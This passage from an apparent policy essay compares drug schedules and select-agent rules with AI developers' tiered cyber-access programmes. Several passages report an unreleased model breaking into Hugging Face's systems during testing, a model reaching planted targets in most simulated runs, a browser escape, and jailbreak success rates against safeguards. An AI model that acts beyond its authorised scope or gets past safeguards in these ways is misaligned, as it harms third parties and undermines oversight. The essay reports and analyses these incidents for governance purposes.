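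When the select agent rules came into force in 2003, the FBI hadn't finished its background checks by the November deadline. The government gave provisional approval to researchers who had sent in all their paperwork, according to Perkel's *US Amends Select Agent Regs*. An AI developer that suddenly required checks for an existing capability could face the same choice between locking out legitimate users and admitting people it hadn't vetted.

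The list has a stricter category, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse causing mass casualties or devastating economic effects. It includes anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. Institutions that hold these agents must judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and must keep watching for warning signs afterwards. The monitoring is needed because people can change after they pass a one-time background check.

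Researchers can hold small amounts of some toxins without registering. Since January 2025, for instance, the limit for certain cone-snail toxins has been 200 mg, twice the previous limit, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Living agents have no such allowance, because a laboratory could grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

The same revision removed five agents from the list and moved Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation, into Tier 1. Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from livestock. Laboratories no longer need federal clearance to hold these species, but the biosafety manual still recommends BSL-3 for growing them. The list includes the SARS virus of 2003 but not the virus that causes COVID-19, though growing either in culture calls for BSL-3. American rules set the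 precautions for handling an organism separately from the restrictions on who may hold it.

The programme is still changing. In September 2026 the CDC proposed a standard form for reporting select agents found in places not registered to hold them, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

### What AI tiers could borrow

Biosafety suggests how finely an AI schedule should divide a subject such as virology. The schedule could give the subject a starting rank and then adjust it for each task. Explaining how antibodies recognise a virus would need different checks from designing a variant that escapes them, though both tasks are virology. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are named after biosafety levels, but they set protections for a whole model.

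Assigning tiers by activity requires a clear description of the activity, which is easier to get from a laboratory than from a chatbot user. Researchers write down a procedure before they begin, and the committee can ask questions about it. Someone talking to an AI model may move from a harmless task to a dangerous one within a few messages. The biosafety approach would therefore suit a registered project with a stated aim better than casual conversation.

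Defining activities in a rule is also hard. In July 2026 the US government moved against "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*). Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

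Local decision-making is the other feature worth copying. A university committee knows its scientists and their equipment far better than a federal agency or an AI company does. An AI developer could give access to a university, hospital or security firm, let it approve individual projects, and withdraw access if it approved them carelessly. A local committee may be too lenient with colleagues, which is a reason to include outside members and to send the most dangerous requests to a higher authority. This arrangement also leaves out independent researchers and hobbyists, who have no committee to vouch for them.

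Containment itself is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can study a virus without letting it out, but once an AI model has answered a question, the user can take the answer anywhere. For dangerous knowledge, most of the protection has to come before the answer, so the vetting in the select agent programme is a closer model than the airlocks of BSL-4.

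## Which graded tiers do AI developers already run, and what have they shown?

Some AI developers already vet users much as the select agent programme vets laboratory staff. Their most detailed schemes cover cybersecurity, where a request to find the flaws in a program may come from its owner or from someone planning to attack it. The developer rates each new model by the harm it could do and uses the rating to set how strict the safeguards are for the general public. Users who pass this vetting get looser safeguards.

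### How a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, so OpenAI must have strong safeguards ready before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical opens a new route, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Version 2, from April 2025, is the latest, but OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

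In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, Astra became the first model it rated Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.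 In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which began in September 2023 with AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on biosafety levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set in place in time. Under version 2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with ASL-2 protections if the model's abilities were well short of every threshold. If the model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to add the ASL-3 protections and, while doing so,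 test the model again to confirm that it didn't need anything stronger.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the safety levels are now in an appendix. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with reports that estimate the risk from all its released models. The policy's current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic. The WHO similarly replaced fixed biosafety levels with risk assessment, and both approaches have the drawback that assessments depend on judgement.

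Anthropic has been fairly open about the difficulty of judging which safeguards a model needs. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In 2024 it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. A model tested that way can look weaker than it is and be given too few safeguards, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

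The thresholds apply to a whole model, but a single dangerous ability is enough to trigger them. Most of Astra's users will never ask it to attack a browser, so the developers need a way to release the model while restricting that ability to people who need it for their work.

### One model under two names

Anthropic runs two access tiers for a single model, with Claude Fable as the public version and Claude Mythos as the restricted one. Fable's safeguards block most advanced cybersecurity work, and Mythos has lighter safeguards.

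Because both versions use the same model, Anthropic doesn't have to train a second one and can move a customer between versions by changing a setting. But an attacker with an ordinary Fable account is already using the same model as the defenders. Drug wholesalers keep Schedule II stock in a separate vault, whereas here only the safeguards block access to the restricted capabilities.

One tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme removes some safeguards from a general-purpose model. A higher tier also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity and doesn't offer to the public.

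### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic started with two separate schemes. Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, let organisations that look after the most critical software use the Claude model Mythos. The first Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams lighter safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet. In October, Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

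The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, whose tiers depend on the kind of work the user does. Each tier's requirements include those of the tier before it. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that plays the attacker in such exercises, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break in.

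| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of offensive security work, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
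| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

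Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They show a government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Ordinary secure programming needs no approval, so anyone can use the public models to review code or patch known problems.

For the Red Team tier, Anthropic wants evidence it can check with a third party. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. The required evidence is roughly the context Wybitul asked for, since it comes from outside the conversation and takes time and money to fake.

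The security controls are harder to check. Anthropic's software can turn off access for a team whose login keys break the rules, but organisations only attest that they run background checks or limit network traffic. The DEA, by contrast, sends inspectors to drug manufacturers every year.

Approved users may not pass their access on. They can work on their own organisation's systems, but a firm that wants to use Claude for clients must apply separately for each service. Under the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only the finished work, not the raw output. Drug law similarly lets controlled drugs pass only between registrants until they reach a patient.

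Some activities remain forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request whose author states a malicious purpose

This list serves the same purpose as the proposal's Closed tier, where no proof is enough to gain access. Most of its entries describe harmful results, which nobody needs in order to test a system's defences. The last entry will catch only careless attackers.

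The US government takes part only in the Specialized tier, where it and Anthropic review every application together. The tier is for teams that test flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfers, and existing Glasswing members are moving into it, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot scheme based on identity and trust, with an invitation-only route for researchers who needed more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million of free use to defensive work.

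In August, OpenAI expanded the scheme and divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for authorised attack. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid account, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a small device they need to sign in. Only organisations can apply for Red. Even after approval, an administrator or user must switch Daybreak on, so an approved company's other work stays under the standard safeguards.

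The effect of a tier also depends on the model, as these examples from OpenAI's current rules show.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

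A Blue user must therefore choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one that applies the same limits to them as to everyone else. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it said Blue users would get the model's advanced cyber abilities after an initial group of testers. The current rules still reserve those abilities for Red users, though OpenAI says it is working on extending access.

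OpenAI also has a stricter setting than the public one for accounts it judges to be higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from these accounts, and monitoring covers more of their activity. Neither drug schedules nor biosafety levels single people out in this way, although the select agent rules bar some people completely. A schedule for AI could include such a setting, but the people placed in it might never know, and they would have no obvious way to appeal.

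### Biology, voices and Google's models

Anthropic's plans for tiers in biology go back to October 2024, when it described the safeguards it intended to build against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most users would get the standard safeguards. A partner who needed looser ones, for safety testing for example, would be vetted for trustworthiness and for the benefits of the work. Anthropic called the vetting a "compensating control", meaning that extra scrutiny of the user makes up for the looser safeguards. The verification programme for Claude Fable 5.2 now serves as that control for teams working in biology.

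Developers of voice-cloning tools require consent from the person whose voice is copied. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. It gave access to a small group of partners and required them to get the original speaker's explicit consent. Microsoft makes customers apply for its custom voice service and supply a recording in which the speaker agrees. Neither arrangement depends much on the customer's profession, which fits Solaiman's point that the harm depends on whether the person depicted consented.

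Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. The company's best-known graded release is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. In 2024 Google DeepMind let anyone use it through a website for non-commercial research, but gave the downloadable parameters only to academics who applied. This is a form of tiered access, but the ban on commercial use protects Google's own drug-discovery business as well as the public.

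### What approval changes

OpenAI measured how much each cyber tier loosens a model's restrictions. It wrote a set of advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login, and counted how many the models completed. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the results.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
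| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, the public would get answers to 15, Blue users to 20 and Red users to 950. Blue makes so little difference because it removes only the filters around the model, not GPT-5.6 Sol's training to refuse such requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less often.

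One published example is a request for a tool that gets past the prompts protecting a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief would want this tool, but so might a penetration tester who needs to show a client what could be stolen. Once a Red user requests it, the main protection left is the check OpenAI made before approving the organisation.

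OpenAI chose test requests that fall within Red's scope, so the 2.0% doesn't show how much Blue helps with the work it is meant for, such as analysing malware. The test also measures how often a model responds, which is little evidence of whether the response would work.

The models differ more in which requests they refuse than in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym. But Sol with Blue access did best on the harder ExploitBench under the standard step limit, and Sol also did better on an internal test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. So Red mostly gives users permission to use abilities that the general-purpose model largely has already. The strength of the public model's safeguards therefore matters at least as much as the vetting.

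### What defenders found, and what they fixed

Project Glasswing offers the best evidence of what approved users do with their access. It began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. At that point, Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

Later counts are much larger, but they measure different things. Some use CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

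| What was counted | Number | Period in 2026 | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified vulnerabilities found by partners | At least 129,000 | April to July | Anthropic's survey of some partners |
| Vulnerabilities from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software | 5,500 | April to October | Anthropic |
| Findings in Anthropic's public ledger for open-source software | 37,966 | Up to 2 November | Anthropic's ledger, as VulnCheck read it |
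| Ledger findings marked as fixed | 217 | Up to 2 November | Anthropic's ledger, as VulnCheck read it |
| CVEs that credit Anthropic | 442 | Up to 9 November | VulnCheck |

The first two figures come from Claims Journal, which also reports that more than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey. That estimate assumes the other partners found flaws at a similar rate. If the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer, the real figure would be lower. The ledger probably has so many more entries than the 5,500 because it includes unconfirmed findings.

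VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most critical assessment. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security vulnerabilities, points out that the 217 fixes amount to about one for every 175 findings. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after the start of September but recorded only 15 more fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, and says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

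Those 34 reports come from one project and are too few to settle the matter. The ledger also covers only part of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism partly justified. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, nothing appears in the ledger, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part. I would expect fixes to be slowest there, because volunteers maintain much open-source software. The 217 is therefore a poor guide to the whole programme, but a fair warning about what happens when a small group with a powerful model sends its findings to people who don't have time to deal with them.

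Figures from outside Anthropic's programme point to a real increase in discoveries. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing fits Glasswing, but other AI models were also improving then, and the data can't separate their effects from Glasswing's.

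Finding a flaw makes a system safer only if someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities without yet achieving "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company had already announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and has since offered open-source projects free scans on request. An access programme may therefore need to fund work outside the tier before the access does much good.

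### Refusals and queues

Tiers make some legitimate work harder. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they could interrupt work not obviously connected to security. Anthropic tells even approved users that they may still run into refusals for work their tier allows.

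During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, says the people responding to the break-in could not use frontier models to help them. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes this gap.

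It does so only for organisations that apply before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is slow for an organisation already under attack, though quick for an application review. High demand is pushing its Red Team reviews past their two-week target, but applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait. In an emergency, drug law lets a doctor phone in a Schedule II prescription and send the paperwork within seven days. An AI developer could copy this by giving a known organisation short emergency access, followed by a full review.

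Queues also favour large organisations. An established testing firm can send Anthropic a link to its accreditation, while a smaller one has to assemble four kinds of evidence, and an independent researcher can't apply for the Red Team tier at all. That may be sensible, because an organisation has more to lose than an individual. But neither company has published how many applications it rejects or how many of the rejected applicants were legitimate, so it is hard to tell whether the tiers admit the right people.

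### Attackers, and the models themselves

An access tier protects the public only if the safeguards on the tiers below it hold. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US and British government testers found weaknesses in the company's safeguards before and after release, and that the company made changes in response.

OpenAI has published figures for the safeguards it trains into its models. On its own collection of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's training, and an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts, so the chance of success against the whole system should be lower, though the figures don't show by how much.

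Tiers also do nothing about harm that a model causes without a malicious user, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which no customer ordered. OpenAI later simulated the conditions of that test, with its usual safeguards switched off, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Approved users who get looser safeguards may therefore lose some protection from the model's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that checks an AI agent's riskier actions before they run. It also advises them to keep agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

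These measurements count completed requests, discovered flaws, refusals and days of waiting, so they don't show whether the tiers have reduced misuse. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, but that could be because defenders fixed them first or because attackers weren't interested in them. The lack of visible abuse of GPT-2 also had more than one explanation.

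Direct measurement would be difficult, because a victim can rarely tell which model, if any, helped the attacker, and someone turned away by one company may go to another. Developers could still publish more. Anthropic requires most participants in its cyber programme to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. It could use those records to report how often approved users in each tier broke the rules and how long it took to notice, and compare their rate of violations with that of ordinary accounts. If approved users misused the models as often as everyone else, the vetting would not be separating honest users from dangerous ones.

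## How do things move between tiers, and how fast?

Anthropic and OpenAI each reorganised their cyber tiers within about six months of launching them. A company can do that by announcing new rules, but American drug law allows only a few ways to reclassify, or "reschedule", a drug. The main one can be slow, as marijuana's case shows.

### Five routes between drug schedules

Most changes to a drug's schedule go through the same formal rulemaking used to add a drug, which generally takes months or years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. Three other routes avoid most of this process.

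| Route | Who starts it | Direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Any interested party | Either | Usually years |
| Agency action | The DEA or the health department | Either | Months or years |
| Emergency order | The DEA | Only into Schedule I | At least 30 days' notice |
| Act of Congress | Congress | Either | As fast as Congress can pass a law |
| Treaty duty | The Attorney General | Either | No evaluation, findings or hearing needed |

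The emergency order is for new drugs that spread too fast for a full rulemaking. The DEA must find that control is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, but it considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. Courts cannot review the order. It lapses after two years, or three if the DEA has begun the full process. In February 2018 the DEA used this power against chemical relatives of fentanyl, which Congress later listed permanently.

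An emergency order cannot move a drug out of a schedule, but an order under the DEA's treaty power can, even though drug treaties exist mainly to make countries restrict drugs. In June 2018 the FDA approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabis. Three months later the DEA used its treaty power to put the product in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule.

### Marijuana's first fifty years

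Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. The health department had recommended keeping it there at least until studies then under way were finished, so the placement began as provisional. But the Act set no date for reviewing it, and it was left to objectors to seek a change.

NORML, a group that campaigns to reform marijuana laws, petitioned to change marijuana's schedule in 1972. After hearing the evidence, the DEA's administrative law judge recommended moving it to Schedule II in 1988, but the head of the agency rejected the recommendation. An appeals court sent the case back to the agency to reconsider. The DEA denied the petition in *Marijuana Scheduling Petition; Denial of Petition; Remand* (1992), 20 years after NORML filed it, because it found that marijuana had no currently accepted medical use.

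The DEA judged medical use by five conditions:

- The drug's chemistry is known and reproducible.
- There are adequate safety studies.
- Adequate, well-controlled trials show that it works.
- Qualified experts accept it.
- The scientific evidence is widely available.

Later petitions failed too, including two that the DEA denied in August 2016.

### The review that began in 2022

On 6 October 2022, President Biden asked for a quick review of marijuana's schedule. The health department then introduced a new two-part test of medical use. Licensed practitioners must have widespread experience of using the drug under state medical programmes, and there must be "some credible scientific support" for at least one of those uses. In August 2023 the department concluded that marijuana passed and recommended moving it to Schedule III.

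The DEA's older test required something close to FDA approval, so the two agencies could look at the same evidence and disagree. On 16 February 2024, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government binding legal advice, concluded that passing the new test was enough even for a drug that failed the old one, and that the DEA had read the Act too narrowly (Bureaucracy Times, *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree*, 2026). The Office set out its reasons in an opinion that April.

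The Justice Department proposed the move to Schedule III on 21 May 2024. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) gives the official account of what followed. More than 160 people and organisations asked to take part in a hearing, and the agency's head chose 25 of them. The judge held preliminary sessions, ruled that some of the 25 had no legal standing and set a detailed timetable. On 13 January 2025 the judge halted the proceedings while two participants appealed a ruling. The hearing never resumed, and the judge retired.

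On 18 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete the rulemaking as quickly as the law allowed. The DEA decided it would be quickest to cancel the old hearing and begin a new one, and did so in April 2026.

In the same month, without waiting for the new hearing, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used the treaty power to move two groups of products to Schedule III immediately: FDA-approved products containing marijuana, and marijuana products sold under a state medical licence. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including marijuana sold by state-licensed recreational shops, so a product's schedule now depends on its approval or licence. A drug-testing trade association and a pharmaceutical company challenged the order, and in September an appeals court refused to suspend it while the case continues, as Angell reported in *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana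 Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move* (2026).

The new hearing, on the rest of the market, opened on 29 June 2026 with a deadline of 15 July. The DEA admitted seven outside participants, all opposed to rescheduling, including a group of four states, Tennessee's state investigators and the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana (DEA, 2026). The DEA's rules reserve hearings for people whom a proposal would harm, which favours opponents when the proposal is to loosen control. NORML and other reform groups couldn't take part, so only the government argued for the change, which the DEA itself had resisted for half a century.

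### What the auditors found

In September 2026, while the judge was preparing a recommendation, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how the DEA and the FDA scheduled drugs from 2020 to 2025. The Drug Report, an outlet that opposes rescheduling, gives the GAO's main findings in *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026).

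The GAO found that the DEA had no policies or procedures for evaluating or scheduling a substance, and that the FDA had none for carrying out evaluations or developing recommendations. FDA officials said their agency had never defined "potential for abuse", which every schedule depends on, and that they relied on "professional judgment" instead. The GAO warned that these gaps could make future decisions inconsistent, and both agencies accepted its recommendations.

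The DEA had requested and considered a health department evaluation for all 95 substances that required one. It had published final rules for 84 of them, and all 84 matched the health department's recommendation. These figures cover only finished cases, however, and disagreement between the agencies may lead to a long delay rather than a final rule that contradicts the advice, as it has so far with marijuana.

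The GAO made no finding about marijuana, as Hasse noted in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026). Opponents of rescheduling seized on FDA officials' statement to the auditors that the two-part test was "an additional framework" and had not replaced other ways of showing medical use. Three participants asked the judge to reopen the hearing, and on 29 September the judge paused the case to consider this. In October the judge refused but let the parties file further briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026).

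Those briefs were in by 6 November. The DEA maintained that the GAO report did not undermine the proposal, while opponents argued that the procedural failings had caused irreparable damage, as Angell reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). The DEA has to make the final decision after the judge's recommendation, which was still to come.

### Is the way out of Schedule I too narrow?

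Mikos (2024), in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, argues that the DEA's tests make it almost impossible for a drug to leave Schedule I. A drug needs an accepted medical use to leave, and the agency has wanted controlled trials as proof. Schedule I makes those trials slow and expensive, which helps keep the drug there. Researchers need a special registration, secure storage and a legal supply, and for decades a single university grew nearly all the marijuana they could use. Few companies will pay for large trials of a plant they can't patent.

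The argument for a demanding test is that it guards against releasing a drug too early, because controlled trials can show that a popular treatment doesn't work or causes harm that doctors hadn't noticed. The two-part test gives weight to how many practitioners already use a drug, and that number can rise without any new science because a state's voters legalised it. The Drug Report adds that marijuana would have failed the older standard, and that the FDA official who oversaw the review acknowledged at the hearing that the agency had set that standard aside. Mikos observes that advocates of other drugs could now use the two-part test, which is a benefit or a danger depending on the drug.

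A company ran trials of Epidiolex, a purified cannabis extract, and won approval, so calling such trials impossible is too strong. But that doesn't help the plant itself, which no single company owns. Opponents of rescheduling have a good case for demanding evidence, but the demand is fair only if researchers can gather it. An AI capability could face the same problem, because if nobody may use it, nobody can show that it would benefit defenders or vaccine researchers. A small group of vetted users, such as the first partners in Project Glasswing, can supply that evidence before a regulator decides on wider access.

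### A list with a built-in review

Under the select agent programme, the law requires the CDC and the Department of Agriculture to review their lists at least every two years, even if nobody has petitioned for a change. This makes the agencies responsible for checking whether each organism still belongs on them.

A regular review still doesn't guarantee a quick decision. In January 2016 the agencies proposed removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock, from the list. A year later they decided to leave the list unchanged. The species came off in January 2025, nine years after the first proposal.

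Additions can be much faster. In November 2021 the CDC added hybrids that put disease-causing parts of the 2003 SARS virus into the virus that causes COVID-19. It used an interim rule, which took effect on the day of publication and invited comments afterwards. The CDC could have done the same for *Brucella*, but keeping an organism on the list for another year looked safe, unlike leaving a new hybrid uncontrolled. Because of the delay over *Brucella*, laboratories continued to face background checks and inspections, and chose not to attempt some experiments.

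### The Astra delay

AI developers can tighten access even faster, at least before a model is public. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because the model had reached critical hacking ability during safety testing. Days later, according to Axios, it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had reached only the lower High threshold.

By December, less than four months after announcing the delay, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public but kept its most dangerous capability in a higher tier.

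OpenAI needed no outside approval to hold Astra back or to loosen the restriction later. Holding it back took nothing away from customers. Withdrawing a released model is more disruptive, as Anthropic's users found in June 2026 when the company had to take two models offline. OpenAI designed the safeguards, ran or commissioned the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. Four months is quick, but that doesn't show that the decision was right.

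### Why tightening is usually faster

| Change | Direction | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drug order | Tighter | DEA gives notice | Order takes effect | 30 days or more |
| SARS hybrids join the select agent list | Tighter | Rule published, November 2021 | Same day | Immediate |
| Epidiolex enters Schedule V | Looser | FDA approval, June 2018 | September 2018 | 3 months |
| Medical marijuana enters Schedule III | Looser | Executive order, December 2025 | April 2026 | 4 months |
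| Astra becomes public, with cyber limits | Looser | Delay announced, August 2026 | By December 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Review of all marijuana | Looser | October 2022 | Undecided in November 2026 | Over 4 years |
| *Brucella* leaves the select agent list | Looser | First proposal, January 2016 | January 2025 | 9 years |
| NORML's petition on marijuana | Looser | 1972 | Denied in 1992 | 20 years |

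These cases are not a random sample, and whether a move tightens or loosens control doesn't fully explain its speed. Painkillers containing hydrocodone took 15 years to move up to Schedule II after a petition in 1999, when millions of patients were already taking them. Britain moved cannabis down a class in 2004 and back up in 2009. Control tightens quickly when few people depend on what is being restricted, and it loosens quickly when one official can order the change.

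Officials also have more to fear from loosening controls than from keeping them. When they release something too early, the victims are visible and the blame is easy to assign, but hardly anyone notices the patients who went untreated or the experiments that were never run because a release came too late. Leaning toward restriction also makes sense for AI, because a developer can't recall an answer once a model has given it. That justifies acting quickly when a dangerous capability appears, but not keeping every emergency restriction in place through a 20-year dispute.

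The slow pace would do more harm in AI than in drug policy, because marijuana has changed little since its review began. President Biden asked for that review eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the same pace, regulators would still be deciding who may use the ChatGPT of 2022, long after much stronger systems had become public.

### Triggers, deadlines and expiry dates

A trigger is an event that starts a review without anyone requesting it. OpenAI's Critical threshold already works this way for tightening access, and loosening access needs triggers too. A review could start when safeguards have withstood an agreed set of attacks, when a freely downloadable model has the same capability, or when approved users have gone six months with few violations. OpenAI's plan to give Daybreak Blue users Astra's advanced cyber abilities has no public trigger or date, so outsiders can't tell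 whether it is late.

Deadlines work better when missing them has a consequence. Drug law has a good model for new medicines: once the FDA has approved one and the health department has recommended a schedule, the DEA has 90 days to issue a rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The agencies that oversee select agents must review their list every two years but don't have to change it, so they could review *Brucella* repeatedly without removing it. An AI schedule could let a proposed move take effect provisionally if the reviewers miss their deadline, except for the most dangerous capabilities.

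An expiry date requires whoever wants to keep a restriction to justify it. An emergency drug order ends after three years at most unless the DEA has made its full case or Congress steps in. If marijuana's placement in 1970 had carried the same limit, the government would have had to justify it by 1973, when the studies it was waiting for were new. However, a necessary control could lapse because an overworked agency ran out of time. To reduce that risk, a capability whose restriction expires could drop one tier, for example from Credentialed to Identified, instead of opening to everyone. For direct help with a biological weapon, the expiry date should trigger a new decision with published reasons, and the capability should stay closed until reviewers have made that decision.

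## How do people game the tiers?

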